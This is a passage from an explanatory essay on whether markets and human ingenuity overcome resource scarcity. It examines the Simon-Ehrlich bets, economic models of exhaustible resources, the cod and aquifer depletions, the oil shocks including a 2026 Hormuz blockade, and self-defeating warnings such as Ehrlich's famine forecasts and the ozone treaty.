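Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new set of bets in 1995, at $1,000 each. Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* lists the first few: the years 2002 to 2004 would be warmer on average than 1992 to 1994, and the air would contain more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in 2004 than in 1994. Simon refused. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, he objected that these were not measures of human welfare, and said the offer was like a bet on the conditions for athletes when he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics. His objection was reasonable, since he had never claimed that the air would contain less carbon dioxide. But the original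 bet covered only metals, which had owners and prices, so it left out resources such as the atmosphere, which has neither.

### What prices can prove about scarcity

Prices change for many reasons besides scarcity. Kiel and colleagues mention recessions, political upheaval in producing countries, cartels and speculation. More recently, Mining.com's *RANKED* (2026) reports that the price of copper rose by 40% during 2025 and reached a record $14,500 a tonne in January 2026. Flanagan reports that analysts blamed the record American price mainly on uncertainty about tariffs, and the trade figures support them. American imports of refined copper nearly doubled in 2025, from 903,000 tons to 1.7 million. Stocks in the country rose from 123,000 tons to 450,000 as buyers stockpiled copper, which raises the price even if consumption doesn't increase.

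Supply was tight as well. GlobalData's *Global Copper Mining Market Analysis* puts growth in world mine output at only 0.8% in 2025 and forecasts 2.3% for 2026. Indonesia's output fell by about 300,000 tons in 2025, while Congo's rose by about 200,000. Mining.com also mentions expected demand from AI. None of this suggests that the world is close to exhausting its copper. The poorer ore at several American mines is a sign of depletion, but it is only one influence on the price. If copper stayed this expensive for 15 or 20 years, long enough for companies to open new mines and for manufacturers to redesign their products, scarcity would explain the price much better than tariffs.

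A low price does not prove abundance either. Nordhaus calculated how the price of a fuel would change if its owners followed Hotelling's rule, the interest rate was 10% and the royalty started at 5% of the price. The price rises by only 8% in the first decade, then by 19%, 41%, 76% and 112% in the next four. The royalty grows by 10% a year throughout, but at first it is too small a part of the price to raise it much. Prices could therefore stay modest for decades and then surge, even if every owner had planned correctly.

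Nordhaus also doubted that owners plan so far ahead. The calculation requires someone to check that the fuel will last until the backstop takes over, and he thought few people were able, or perhaps willing, to do so over several decades. Investors who buy an oilfield to resell it next year care only about next year's price, and for a time they can be content with a price that includes no royalty. Although he was one of the harshest critics of *The Limits to Growth*, Nordhaus concluded that it took "an act of faith" to believe that the market would find the right price for energy.

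Nordhaus then estimated what efficient prices would be. *A retrospective on The Allocation of Energy Resource by William D. Nordhaus* (Koundouri, Reppas and Souliotis, 2015) reports that his estimates were not far from actual market prices, except for coal and petroleum products. These are large exceptions, because oil and coal supplied most of the world's energy.

Prices stayed stable over a century in which output grew many times over. This is much stronger evidence than the result of one bet, because the effects of recessions and cartels largely cancel out over such a long period. It shows that discovery and invention have kept up with depletion so far, although prices don't directly measure how much is left in the ground.

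### Whether consumption can last on a finite stock

Economists also asked whether adaptation could continue indefinitely. Robert Solow of MIT took up the question after being, in his words, "suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth*. *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production* (Couix, 2019) describes the answers that Solow and Stiglitz published in 1974.

Solow assumed a constant population, no technical progress and a resource that production cannot do without. Yearly output is

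Q = K^a × R^b × L^c

where K is capital such as machines and buildings, R is the amount of the resource used that year, and L is labour. The exponents add up to 1, and in a competitive market each one is the share of income that goes to the owners of that input. The formula lets capital replace the resource almost completely. Production always needs some of the resource, but the amount per unit of output can become as small as one likes. Solow proved that people can then keep the same level of consumption for ever if, and only if, a is greater than b.

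In Nordhaus's later model, a is 0.2 and b is 0.1. With these values, if output and labour stay constant, an economy with twice as much capital can use a quarter as much of the resource, and one with three times as much capital can use a ninth. If people add the amount of capital they started with in every period, resource use runs 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The total never reaches 1.65, so a stock 1.65 times the first period's use would last for ever. If a and b were equal, resource use would run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That total grows without limit, so any finite stock would eventually run out.

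Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, let population grow and technology improve. If population grows at a yearly rate n and technical progress raises output by a yearly rate h, consumption per person can last if

n < h/b

If population grows by 1% a year and b is 0.1, this requires technical progress of just over 0.1% a year. Progress in developed countries had been at least ten times as fast.

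These results depend on how easily capital can replace resources. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. In Solow's formula, the elasticity is always 1. If it is above 1, constant consumption is possible whatever the income shares of capital and resources. If it stays below 1 as the resource becomes very scarce, capital cannot maintain consumption without continuing technical progress.

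In his 1979 chapter, Stiglitz looked for evidence in the history of land. If other inputs could hardly replace land, landowners' share of income should have grown as population rose. Instead it fell, from as much as 50% in earlier centuries to far less. This is encouraging, but Stiglitz admitted that it could not settle the matter, because the important case is an economy with very little of the resource left, and no economy has reached that point. He suspected that optimists and pessimists would go on arguing over the data.

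Another weakness, Couix points out, is that Solow's formula includes none of the kinds of substitution he described in words, such as replacing oil with coal, buying goods that need fewer materials, or building machines that save fuel. The formula has only one resource, one kind of capital and one product. It therefore shows what would follow if capital could replace resources without limit, but not that capital can do so.

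### Human ingenuity and physical limits

Simon's explanation was human ingenuity, which he called the ultimate resource because people can use an idea without using it up. Boudry repeats the argument and cites a stronger version by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who hold that resources become more abundant as population grows, because extra people bring new ideas as well as new demand.

The growth of copper reserves fits this argument well. In 1970 the ground held all the copper it holds today, plus what miners have removed since, but people knew less about how to find and extract it. But Boudry goes too far in claiming that no prediction of resource depletion since the 1970s has come true. Campbell and Laherrère were partly right, because conventional oil output stopped growing at about the time they had predicted. New methods then made up for it, which supports Simon.

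Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist, and his former student Herman Daly thought Simon's kind of optimism ignored physics. They helped found ecological economics, which treats the economy as part of a physical world with limited energy and materials. In his comments on Stiglitz's 1979 chapter, Georgescu-Roegen called the argument that capital can replace resources a "conjuring trick". Capital is made of materials, and a machine can't create the material it works on. In the example with Solow's formula, the economy in the tenth period has ten times its original capital but uses only a hundredth as much of the resource. That hundredth has to supply everything people make in that period, including the new machines.

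The objection is especially strong for energy. People can melt down and reuse copper, but the heat from burnt oil disperses and, as Nordhaus also noted, no one can profitably recapture it. The objection also applies to living systems, since a bigger fishing fleet does not replace fish and a better sawmill does not replace a forest. Daly concluded that the economy should aim for a steady state instead of continued growth.

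Georgescu-Roegen also denied that prices could protect later generations. If only two neighbours could bid for the *Mona Lisa*, he wrote, one might get it for a few dollars because the other hated Renaissance paintings. Oil is similar, because most of the people who will ever want it are not yet alive to bid. Stiglitz answered that future demand does raise the present price, because today's owner can sell to a later owner, who can sell to a later one still. Georgescu-Roegen replied that hardly anyone plans more than about thirty years ahead, and Nordhaus's doubts about investors support that reply. But Georgescu-Roegen misjudged how close the danger was. In 1979 he wrote of the alarming decline of crude oil resources, and world oil output has since grown by more than half.

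Daly renewed the attack in 1997, and Stiglitz (1997) replied in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz* that no one disputed the laws of thermodynamics. He said economists write models with no end date but mean them to answer questions about the next 50 or 60 years. Over that period capital can replace resources, even though capital uses resources too. For example, a more precise machine wastes less material, and drinks cans contained far less aluminium than they had a few years earlier. He agreed that markets handle pollution badly and governments have to correct them.

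In this reply, Stiglitz gives up the claim that consumption can be sustained forever, which Solow's theorem seems to imply. But most of the famous shortage forecasts were about the next few decades, and over that period Stiglitz had the better case. The ecological economists' strongest arguments concern a more distant future and things that markets do not price. Couix judges that neither side proved its claim.

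The two sides disagreed less about materials than their tone suggests. Georgescu-Roegen thought that a shortage of materials might eventually be more serious than a shortage of energy. Solow, too, said that recyclers would never recover a whole pound of copper from a pound in use. If they recover 90% each time, a ton of copper provides ten tons' worth of use before it is all lost, and recovering 95% raises that to twenty.

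## When adaptation fails or comes too slowly

Adaptation kept metals and fuels available because a signal of scarcity, usually a rising price, reached people who could act on it, and they had enough time to act before the shortage became severe. The signal was faulty or too weak for the fish off Newfoundland and the water under the American plains, and people used up supplies they could have kept. In the oil crises of 1973, 1979 and 2026, everyone noticed the signal at once, but supply fell much faster than people could replace the machines that burned the oil.

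### The northern cod

People fished the northern cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland for almost five centuries. In the 1950s and 1960s European and Soviet factory trawlers, which could freeze their catch at sea, joined the local boats. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and had dropped below 150,000 by 1978.

In those years the cod was an open-access resource, meaning that anyone could take from it, so its depletion did not raise each user's costs in time to curb fishing. Unlike an oil company, which can later sell the oil it leaves in the ground, a skipper who left a cod in the sea left it for the next boat. Each crew gained by fishing hard even if all of them knew that the stock was shrinking. The price of cod did not help, because shoppers could buy Icelandic cod or Alaskan pollock instead. These substitutes served people who ate fish but did not help the stock or the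 towns that depended on it.

Canada ended most of the open access in 1977, when it took control of the sea up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Each year, government scientists estimated the size of the stock, and ministers set a quota meant to let fleets catch about a fifth of it. These quotas should have replaced the missing price signal, but the estimates were far too high.

One reason was that the scientists relied partly on how much the big trawlers caught per hour. The usual assumption is

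U = qB

where U is the catch per hour, B is the amount of fish in the sea, and q is the share of the stock that a boat catches in an hour. If q is constant, a falling stock shows up as a falling catch. But captains were buying better sonar and learning where the cod gathered. Suppose q rises by 5% a year while the stock shrinks by 5% a year. After ten years the stock has lost 40% of its fish, and the catch per hour has fallen by less than 3%. Cod also crowd together as their numbers fall, so a trawler that finds a shoal can fill its nets almost as quickly as before.

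If scientists overestimate a fish stock, the quota will be too high. A stock of 1 million tonnes that grows by 20% a year would stay steady under a quota of 200,000 tonnes. If scientists believe there are 2 million tonnes, the same rule gives a quota of 400,000, and the stock shrinks to 800,000 in a year. If they keep overestimating it twofold, it falls to about half its original size in three years. Later assessments found that fleets in the 1980s had taken at least twice the intended share.

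Inshore fishermen, who used traps and small boats close to the coast, complained from the early 1980s that they were catching fewer and smaller cod. Because they could not follow the shoals as trawlers did, their catches gave a better warning, but they did not set the quotas. Early in 1989 government scientists sharply lowered their estimates, and the existing rule then implied a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous quota. Ministers allowed 235,000 tonnes because they feared for jobs in the fish plants. They therefore had the warning for the last three years before the collapse but acted on only part of it.

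On 2 July 1992 Canada banned commercial fishing of the northern cod, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The mass of spawning fish had by then fallen by more than 90% since the early 1960s. Unusually cold water may have killed many cod around 1990, though researchers still disagree about how many. Even if the cold killed a large share, the fleet had been catching twice as much as it intended, which left the stock no margin for bad years.

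The government expected the ban to last two years, but it lasted 32. Canada reopened the fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised this to 38,000 in 2025, still less than a twentieth of the 1968 catch. Government scientists now class the stock as "cautious", between critical and healthy. Part of that improvement came from a revision in 2023, when they extended their model back to 1954 and lowered the threshold for the critical zone. The revision moved the stock out of the critical zone without any increase in the number of fish.

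### Water under the High Plains

Farmers above the High Plains aquifer, often called the Ogallala, have had a signal that is more accurate than the Newfoundland fleets' but very faint. The aquifer lies under parts of eight American states, from South Dakota to Texas. The US Geological Survey estimated that by 2019 it had lost about 350 cubic kilometres of water, or 9% of its original recoverable water, since large-scale pumping began around 1950.

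Water levels in Nebraska have hardly changed, while those in Texas have fallen by more than 12 metres on average. David Steward and colleagues estimated in 2013 that farmers in Kansas had already pumped 30% of the state's share of the aquifer and would pump another 39% within 50 years if they carried on as before. Rain and rivers were replacing only 15% of what they took.

Depletion raises a farmer's costs only slightly, even though the pump has to lift water from deeper down. Lifting a cubic metre of water by ten metres takes about 0.045 kilowatt-hours of electricity if the pump is 60% efficient, which costs less than half a cent at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A hectare of maize might need 4,000 cubic metres in a season, so a ten-metre fall in the water table adds about $18 to the cost of a crop worth around $2,000. Farmers get a strong warning only much later, when the layer of water is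 so thin that wells can't deliver enough in the hottest weeks, and by then most of the water is gone. A farmer who saves water also can't be sure of keeping it, because the neighbours' pumps may draw it away.

Farmers can sometimes make up for a missing price signal themselves. In 2013 farmers in Sheridan 6, a district in north-western Kansas, agreed to a five-year limit meant to cut pumping by a fifth. Their wells had meters, so they could check each other's compliance. They cut more than they had planned, partly by growing less maize, and lost little or no income. Governments did something similar worldwide when they restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists could measure the damage, but market prices didn't reflect it. Measurement can therefore stand in for a price, as long as the measurements are roughly right and the people who receive them have the power to limit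 use.

### The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. In the winter of 1978–79, strikes and revolution shut down most of Iran's oil industry. Both shortages had political causes rather than geological ones, but many people took the queues at petrol stations as confirmation of *The Limits to Growth*.

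| | 1973–74 | 1979–80 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Arab production cuts and embargo | Revolution in Iran, then war with Iraq | War with Iran and blockade of the Strait of Hormuz |
| Largest loss (million barrels a day) | About 4.4 | About 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Share of world supply | 7–8% | About 9% | 12% |
| Price of crude per barrel | About $3 to $12 | About $14 to $37 | About $72 to $120 |
| Joint release of emergency stocks | None | None | 400 million barrels |

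The comparison understates the 2026 loss. The 1979 figure counts only the fall in Iranian output, part of which Saudi Arabia and others made up, while the 2026 figure already subtracts extra oil from elsewhere.

In the weeks after the 1973 oil cuts, governments could do little except make people use less. The Dutch and West German governments banned driving on Sundays, and the United States lowered its speed limit to 55 miles an hour. In 1979, companies and motorists filled their tanks in case prices rose further, which increased demand just as supply fell.

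The changes that took years were more effective. A 1975 American law required carmakers to double the fuel economy of new cars by 1985. Oil began to flow from the British part of the North Sea in 1975 and through a new pipeline across Alaska in 1977. World oil consumption fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983, partly because of a deep recession. It took until 1986, seven years after the second shock, for the new supply and the savings in oil use to overwhelm the producers and for the price to collapse.

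Power stations took even longer to change. France decided in 1974 to build nuclear reactors as fast as it could, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8% in 1973 to 75% in 1990. In most rich countries, oil almost disappeared from electricity generation within two decades. Worldwide, oil's share of all energy fell from about 46% in 1973 to less than 30% in 2024, so an equal loss of oil now affects a smaller part of the economy.

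### The Hormuz crisis

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by blockading the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through it. Shipments of oil, gas and fuels from the Gulf fell from more than 20 million barrels a day in February to 3.8 million by early April, according to Global Trade Review's *Oil demand plummets and inventories shrink amid Middle East crisis*. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for May put world oil supply in April at 95.1 million barrels a day, 12.8 million less than in February.

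This supply was lost because tankers could not leave the Gulf, not because of geology. Producers shut their wells, and the oil stayed underground. *As oil market surplus keeps rising, something's got to give* shows that before the war the IEA had expected supply in 2026 to exceed demand by nearly 4 million barrels a day. When exports recovered in the autumn, output came back quickly. World supply rose by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

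A blockade also comes with far less warning than depletion. A barrel of North Sea crude cost about $63 in early January and only $72 on the eve of the war. The price then jumped to an average of $120 in April, with a high of $144, but by then the supply had already been lost. If motorists replace one car in 15 each year, and every new car had been electric from the first day of the war, cars would have been burning about 1% less fuel by the end of April.

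Within weeks, people could change only where the oil came from and who went without. On 11 March the IEA's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, more than twice the previous record of 182.7 million (Petrequin and Grieshaber 2026). The stocks exist because of the 1973 shock, after which importing countries founded the agency. The first joint release that IEA (2026) lists came only in 1991. But 400 million barrels would have covered April's loss for just 31 days, and members in Europe and the Americas could not start delivering until the end of March.

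Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent some exports to ports outside the strait. Exporters around the Atlantic, including the United States, Brazil and Canada, shipped 3.5 million barrels a day more than in February. Companies and governments together drew 250 million barrels from their stocks in March and April. The agency's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) credits these measures and flexible refiners with preventing a much larger fall in consumption.

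Oil consumption still fell a long way, and in May the world used 5.8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast*. Chemical plants ran short of raw materials, and airlines flew less as jet fuel nearly tripled in price. These cuts count as adaptation to the shortage, and they helped balance the market. But a chemical plant idle for lack of oil is also part of the damage, so a balanced market doesn't show that adaptation spared people much harm.

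A ceasefire in mid-June let some tankers through the Strait of Hormuz, but it broke down and Iran closed the strait again in early July. The IEA calculated in the August edition of its *Oil Market Report* (2026) that by the end of July the world's oil stocks had shrunk by 410 million barrels since the war began, and 8.3 million barrels a day of Gulf output was still shut in. Governments had released about 325 million barrels from their reserves by 7 October and still held about 1.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026).

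By October supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, and stocks rose by 52 million barrels. Crude was becoming plentiful again, but diesel was still scarce because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported record diesel prices in many markets. Extra oil from Brazil couldn't help lorry owners until refineries had the capacity to turn it into diesel.

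The Jerusalem Post reported that the IEA's annual outlook, published on 19 November, put the total loss of oil from the Gulf at 2.8 billion barrels. That is about four weeks of world consumption. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, wrote that the crisis dwarfed the oil shocks of the 1970s. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Mideast crisis ‘largest threat’ to energy security ever*, the outlook found that consumers and high prices were increasingly absorbing the loss "as other buffers are run down".

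Birol's comparison is right about the volume of oil but misleading about the price. The 1973 shock roughly quadrupled the price of crude, whereas the average price in April 2026 was about two thirds higher than just before the war and, adjusted for inflation, below the 1980 average. The prewar surplus, emergency stocks and oil's smaller role in the economy all helped limit the price rise, and the last two resulted from adaptation after the 1970s.

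The slower responses to the 2026 crisis have only begun. Xinhua's November report lists electric vehicles and better fuel economy among the reasons demand for road fuel is recovering slowly. Birol told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification, but the same month's climate talks in Turkey failed to adopt a goal of 35% electrification by 2035. Under policies governments have already set out, the IEA expects electricity's share of the energy consumers use to grow from about 23% to nearly 30%. It warned that weak grids and too few chargers could delay this. Its long-run scenarios for oil have changed little, as one would expect if most of the response depends on equipment that people replace only every ten or twenty years.

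### How early a crash programme must start

In 2005 Robert Hirsch, Roger Bezdek and Robert Wendling tried to work out how much warning the world would need before a peak in oil production. Their study for the US Department of Energy, *Peaking of World Oil Production*, became known as the Hirsch report. They compared what would happen if governments began a crash programme at the peak, ten years before it, or twenty years before it. They did not try to settle when the peak would come.

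The programme would include every measure already technically possible, carried out as fast as possible: more efficient vehicles, plants that turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel, production from tar sands and heavy oil, and better recovery from old fields. Each takes several years to have any effect, because companies first have to design and build factories.

| Start of the crash programme | Result |
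|---|---|
| At the peak | Shortage of liquid fuels for more than 20 years |
| 10 years before | Shortage for about 10 years after the peak |
| 20 years before | Possibly no shortage |

The delay does so much harm because the shortfall grows each year. Suppose that the world produces and uses 100 million barrels a day at the peak, that output then falls by 2% a year, and that demand would otherwise grow by 2% a year. The gap is 4 million barrels a day after one year, 20 million after five and 40 million after ten. If a programme starts at the peak and delivers nothing for its first few years, the gap will already be large when it begins to deliver, and will still be widening.

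No such peak followed, so no one has tested these estimates directly, but the shale boom offers a partial check. American companies raised oil output by about 7 million barrels a day between 2008 and 2019, using techniques that engineers had spent decades developing. This fits Hirsch and his colleagues' view that large changes in fuel supply take a decade or more. It also exposes the main weakness of their study, which assumed that the early start had to come from a government programme. The shale companies had no such programme and were responding to high prices, which began to rise years before any decline in world output.

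The estimates also help explain why depletion is easier to cope with than a blockade. In 2026 a gap of 12.8 million barrels a day opened in two months. At the rates in the example, depletion would take a little over three years to open a gap of that size, and rising prices would give some warning before then.

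## Warnings that change what happens, and the cost of acting on them

Hirsch and his colleagues wanted governments to start a crash programme twenty years before oil output peaked. If governments had done so and no shortage had followed, critics could have called the report a false alarm. A warning is self-defeating if it proves false because people acted on it. If the famous resource warnings were self-defeating, their failures would count in their favour. But anyone whose forecast has failed can make this excuse, so the claim needs evidence.

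### How a forecast can defeat itself

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), describes a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. A footnote describes the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true. Neither can happen in astronomy, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. But people who mine and use copper react to forecasts about it, even though the copper in the ground does not.

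In a common example, an economist forecasts a wheat glut and a fall in price, farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, and the glut never comes. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, gives three conditions for this. People must believe the forecast, their belief must explain what they do, and what they do must be enough to make the forecast false. For a warning of catastrophe, the response must come after the warning, be caused by it, and be large enough to prevent the catastrophe.

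It is usually easy to check the order of events but hard to show that one caused another. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, suggests considering whether the outcome would have changed if people had believed something else. No one can rerun history, so Harel prefers to check how well the same theory predicted events before anyone reacted to it. If it was already failing then, people's reactions probably don't explain its failure.

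Another method is to compare places that took a warning seriously with places that did not. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Little went wrong, and the neurologist Steven Novella, in *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), credits a decade of repairs. But Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* notes that countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States and also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the American work was unnecessary, but not that all of it was, since those countries depended less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired.

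### The famines Ehrlich forecast

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford butterfly researcher, wrote *The Population Bomb* with his wife Anne in the months after a 1966 visit to Delhi. The book came out in May 1968. It attracted little attention at first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. By 1971 it had gone through 20 reprints and sold more than 2 million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. Ehrlich eventually appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

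Ehrlich made unusually specific forecasts. Even a hostile critic, Demsas (2026), credits him for this in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. He expected mass starvation in the 1970s and a substantial rise in the world death rate. He did not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980, and in *New Scientist* in December 1967 he doubted that India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971.

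| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people starve in the 1970s | Famines killed a few million, mostly in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia |
| The world death rate rises substantially | It fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | India had about 170 million more people by then and grew about as much grain per person as in 1968 |
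| India is not self-sufficient in food by 1971 | Grain imports fell from about 10 million tonnes in 1966 to 2 million in 1971, and India was roughly self-sufficient by the end of the decade |

The last of these was right about the date but not the trend. The others were badly wrong, and war and government policy contributed heavily to the famines that did occur. Chronic hunger killed far more people than famine did, but that was also true before 1968, and the share of people who were hungry was falling. According to Reason, daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s.

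Some of Ehrlich's critics make his record look even worse than it was. Michael Fumento's list of Ehrlich's failed predictions, in RealClearMarkets, includes 65 million Americans starving in the 1980s and American life expectancy falling to 42 by 1980. Both come from imaginary histories of the future that Ehrlich wrote for magazines. But the list also includes statements Ehrlich made in earnest, such as an offer to bet at even money that England would not exist in 2000.

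Ehrlich can't easily claim that his warning helped prevent the famines he predicted, because the prologue to *The Population Bomb* forecast mass starvation "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". If a crash programme did prevent them, he was wrong about what such programmes could do.

Ehrlich nevertheless made a version of this defence. According to a summary on PaperBackSwap, a book-trading site, he admitted underestimating the improvement in farming, but also partly credited falling birth rates for the absence of famine. Fewer births could not have made much difference so soon. The world had about 120 million births a year in 1968. If the book had immediately cut births by 10%, far more than anyone could plausibly claim, the world would have had 120 million fewer people in 1979. That is less than 3% of the population, and all of them would have been children under eleven, who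 eat less than adults.

### Where the extra wheat came from

The improvement in farming known as the Green Revolution began in Mexico in 1943, when the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, and the Mexican government started a programme to raise crop yields. Mexico was then importing much of its wheat. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug joined the programme in 1944 and first bred varieties that resisted stem rust, a fungus that had ruined several harvests. He also grew two generations a year, one in the cool highlands and one in the northern lowlands, which halved the time he needed to breed a variety. He kept only plants that did well in both places, so the wheat could grow in many countries.

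The next obstacle was that traditional wheat, which is tall, fell over when farmers fertilised it heavily, because its stalks could not support the larger ears. In the 1950s Borlaug crossed his varieties with a short Japanese wheat whose stiff stalks stayed upright. Farmers could then apply several times as much fertiliser and harvest the extra grain. By the early 1960s Mexican farmers were planting the new wheat, and Indian scientists, who had invited Borlaug to visit in 1963, were testing it.

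The monsoon failed in India in 1965 and 1966. In 1966 the government imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed, the largest seed purchase any country had made. The wheat harvest rose from 11.4 million tonnes in 1967 to 16.5 million in 1968, about a third more than the previous record. Some villages closed their schools to store the grain. In March 1968 the head of the American aid agency gave the Green Revolution its name. *The Population Bomb* appeared two months later, after India had harvested most of its record crop.

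Ehrlich's warning therefore fails the test on timing alone. He became a celebrity only around 1970, when breeders had already produced the wheat and high-yield rice, though the alarm he spread may have helped raise money for later crop research. His warning also fails by Harel's method, because the theory that population was outrunning food fit the evidence poorly even before his readers could react. World grain output per person had risen during the 1950s and 1960s.

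Older warnings about food have a better claim than *The Population Bomb* to have changed what happened. Desrochers points out that the book followed a long line of such warnings. In two American bestsellers of 1948, *Road to Survival* and *Our Plundered Planet*, William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn had already warned that population was outgrowing the land. In 1951 advisers to the Rockefeller Foundation argued that hunger in crowded countries would help communism to spread, and the foundation later took its work to India. In 1959 a team sponsored by the Ford Foundation warned of a huge Indian grain shortage by 1966 and recommended concentrating fertiliser and good seed in the most promising districts. India's government had a further reason to act from 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson began releasing American food aid only a little at a time, partly to make India invest more in farming. Indian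 ministers found this humiliating.

These warnings came before the response, and some of the people responsible for it plainly believed them, but the warnings explain only part of it. The Mexican programme started in 1943, five years before the two bestsellers, to help poor farmers and improve relations with Mexico. Two failed monsoons probably did more than any book to persuade the Indian government to buy the seed. Novella is right that the world avoided famine through deliberate effort, but most of that effort came from people who thought the problem could be solved. Borlaug worried about population too, and in his 1970 Nobel lecture he said that the new crops had only given humanity "a breathing space".

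### The warning about the ozone layer

A much clearer example of a self-defeating warning concerns ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a calculation about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

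Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

When scientists warned that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, no one had yet measured the harm, and estimates of it were unstable. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but by 1984 it expected only 2% to 4%. The United States had nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40%, which no model had predicted. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996, with more time for poor countries.

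The world has since stopped making about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere has been declining since around 2000, and the Antarctic ozone hole has begun to heal. According to a United Nations assessment published in January 2023, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. In a NASA simulation, unrestricted production of CFCs destroyed two thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

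The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol cited the science as their reason for acting, and researchers can measure each link between the treaty and the result, from CFC production to atmospheric chlorine to ozone. No one can trace such links between *The Population Bomb* and the absence of the famines it predicted. The main complication is that governments acted partly on damage they could already see, because the Antarctic ozone hole had been measured. The Protocol was also an easy treaty by the standards of world politics, because a few companies made most of the CFCs and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

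The chemists' forecast was conditional on continued emissions, which makes it easier to judge today. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends that anyone forecasting a catastrophe say what they expect under each possible response. In *The Self-Preventing Prophecy*, the novelist David Brin regrets that no one compiles lists of avoided disasters, and names the ozone hole as one of the few famous examples. Without such a list, anyone counting failed warnings will tend to mistake warnings that prevented disasters for false alarms.

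### Sterilisation in India

If people act on a wrong warning, they suffer the remedy's drawbacks and get no benefit. If the chemists had been mistaken, the world would have bought new refrigerants and spray cans it did not need. The remedies for overpopulation often did much more harm than that.

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no office, made sterilisation one of his main causes. State governments set quotas and passed them down to officials, teachers and policemen, some of whom lost pay if they did not bring in enough people. Some authorities withheld ration cards, licences or housing from men who refused. In the year to March 1977 doctors performed about 8.3 million sterilisations, three times as many as in the year before and almost twice the national target. An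 official inquiry counted more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations.

For a decade, foreign governments and lenders had been pressing India to slow its population growth. Johnson's officials raised family planning in the same talks as food aid, and the World Bank lent money for India's programme. In November 1976, when the campaign was near its height, the bank's president, Robert McNamara, visited India and praised the government's political will.

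Ehrlich openly recommended compulsion. Demsas points out that he wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men who had several children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help. These passages are damning, and he wrote them seven years before the Emergency, but they do not show that he caused the sterilisations carried out during it. Much had already happened before he wrote, which is also why he does not get credit for preventing famine. India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, and in 1967 an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilisation for fathers of three or more children. Ehrlich was supporting that proposal. In 1972–73, before the Emergency, doctors at mass camps and clinics sterilised about 3 million people, many of whom were paid.

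Ehrlich popularised an idea that was already common among Indian planners, American officials and international lenders, and so helped to make coercion respectable. A government that faced no free press and no election turned that idea into 8 million operations in a year. Smithsonian magazine therefore goes too far when it says in a subtitle that his book "triggered a wave of repression around the world".

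The campaign also prevented few births for its size, because many of the men sterilised were older and already had large families. Gandhi's party lost heavily in the March 1977 election, especially in the northern states where officials had used the most force. Sterilisations fell to fewer than a million the following year, and Indian politicians avoided the subject of family planning for years afterwards.

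### Song Jian and the one-child policy

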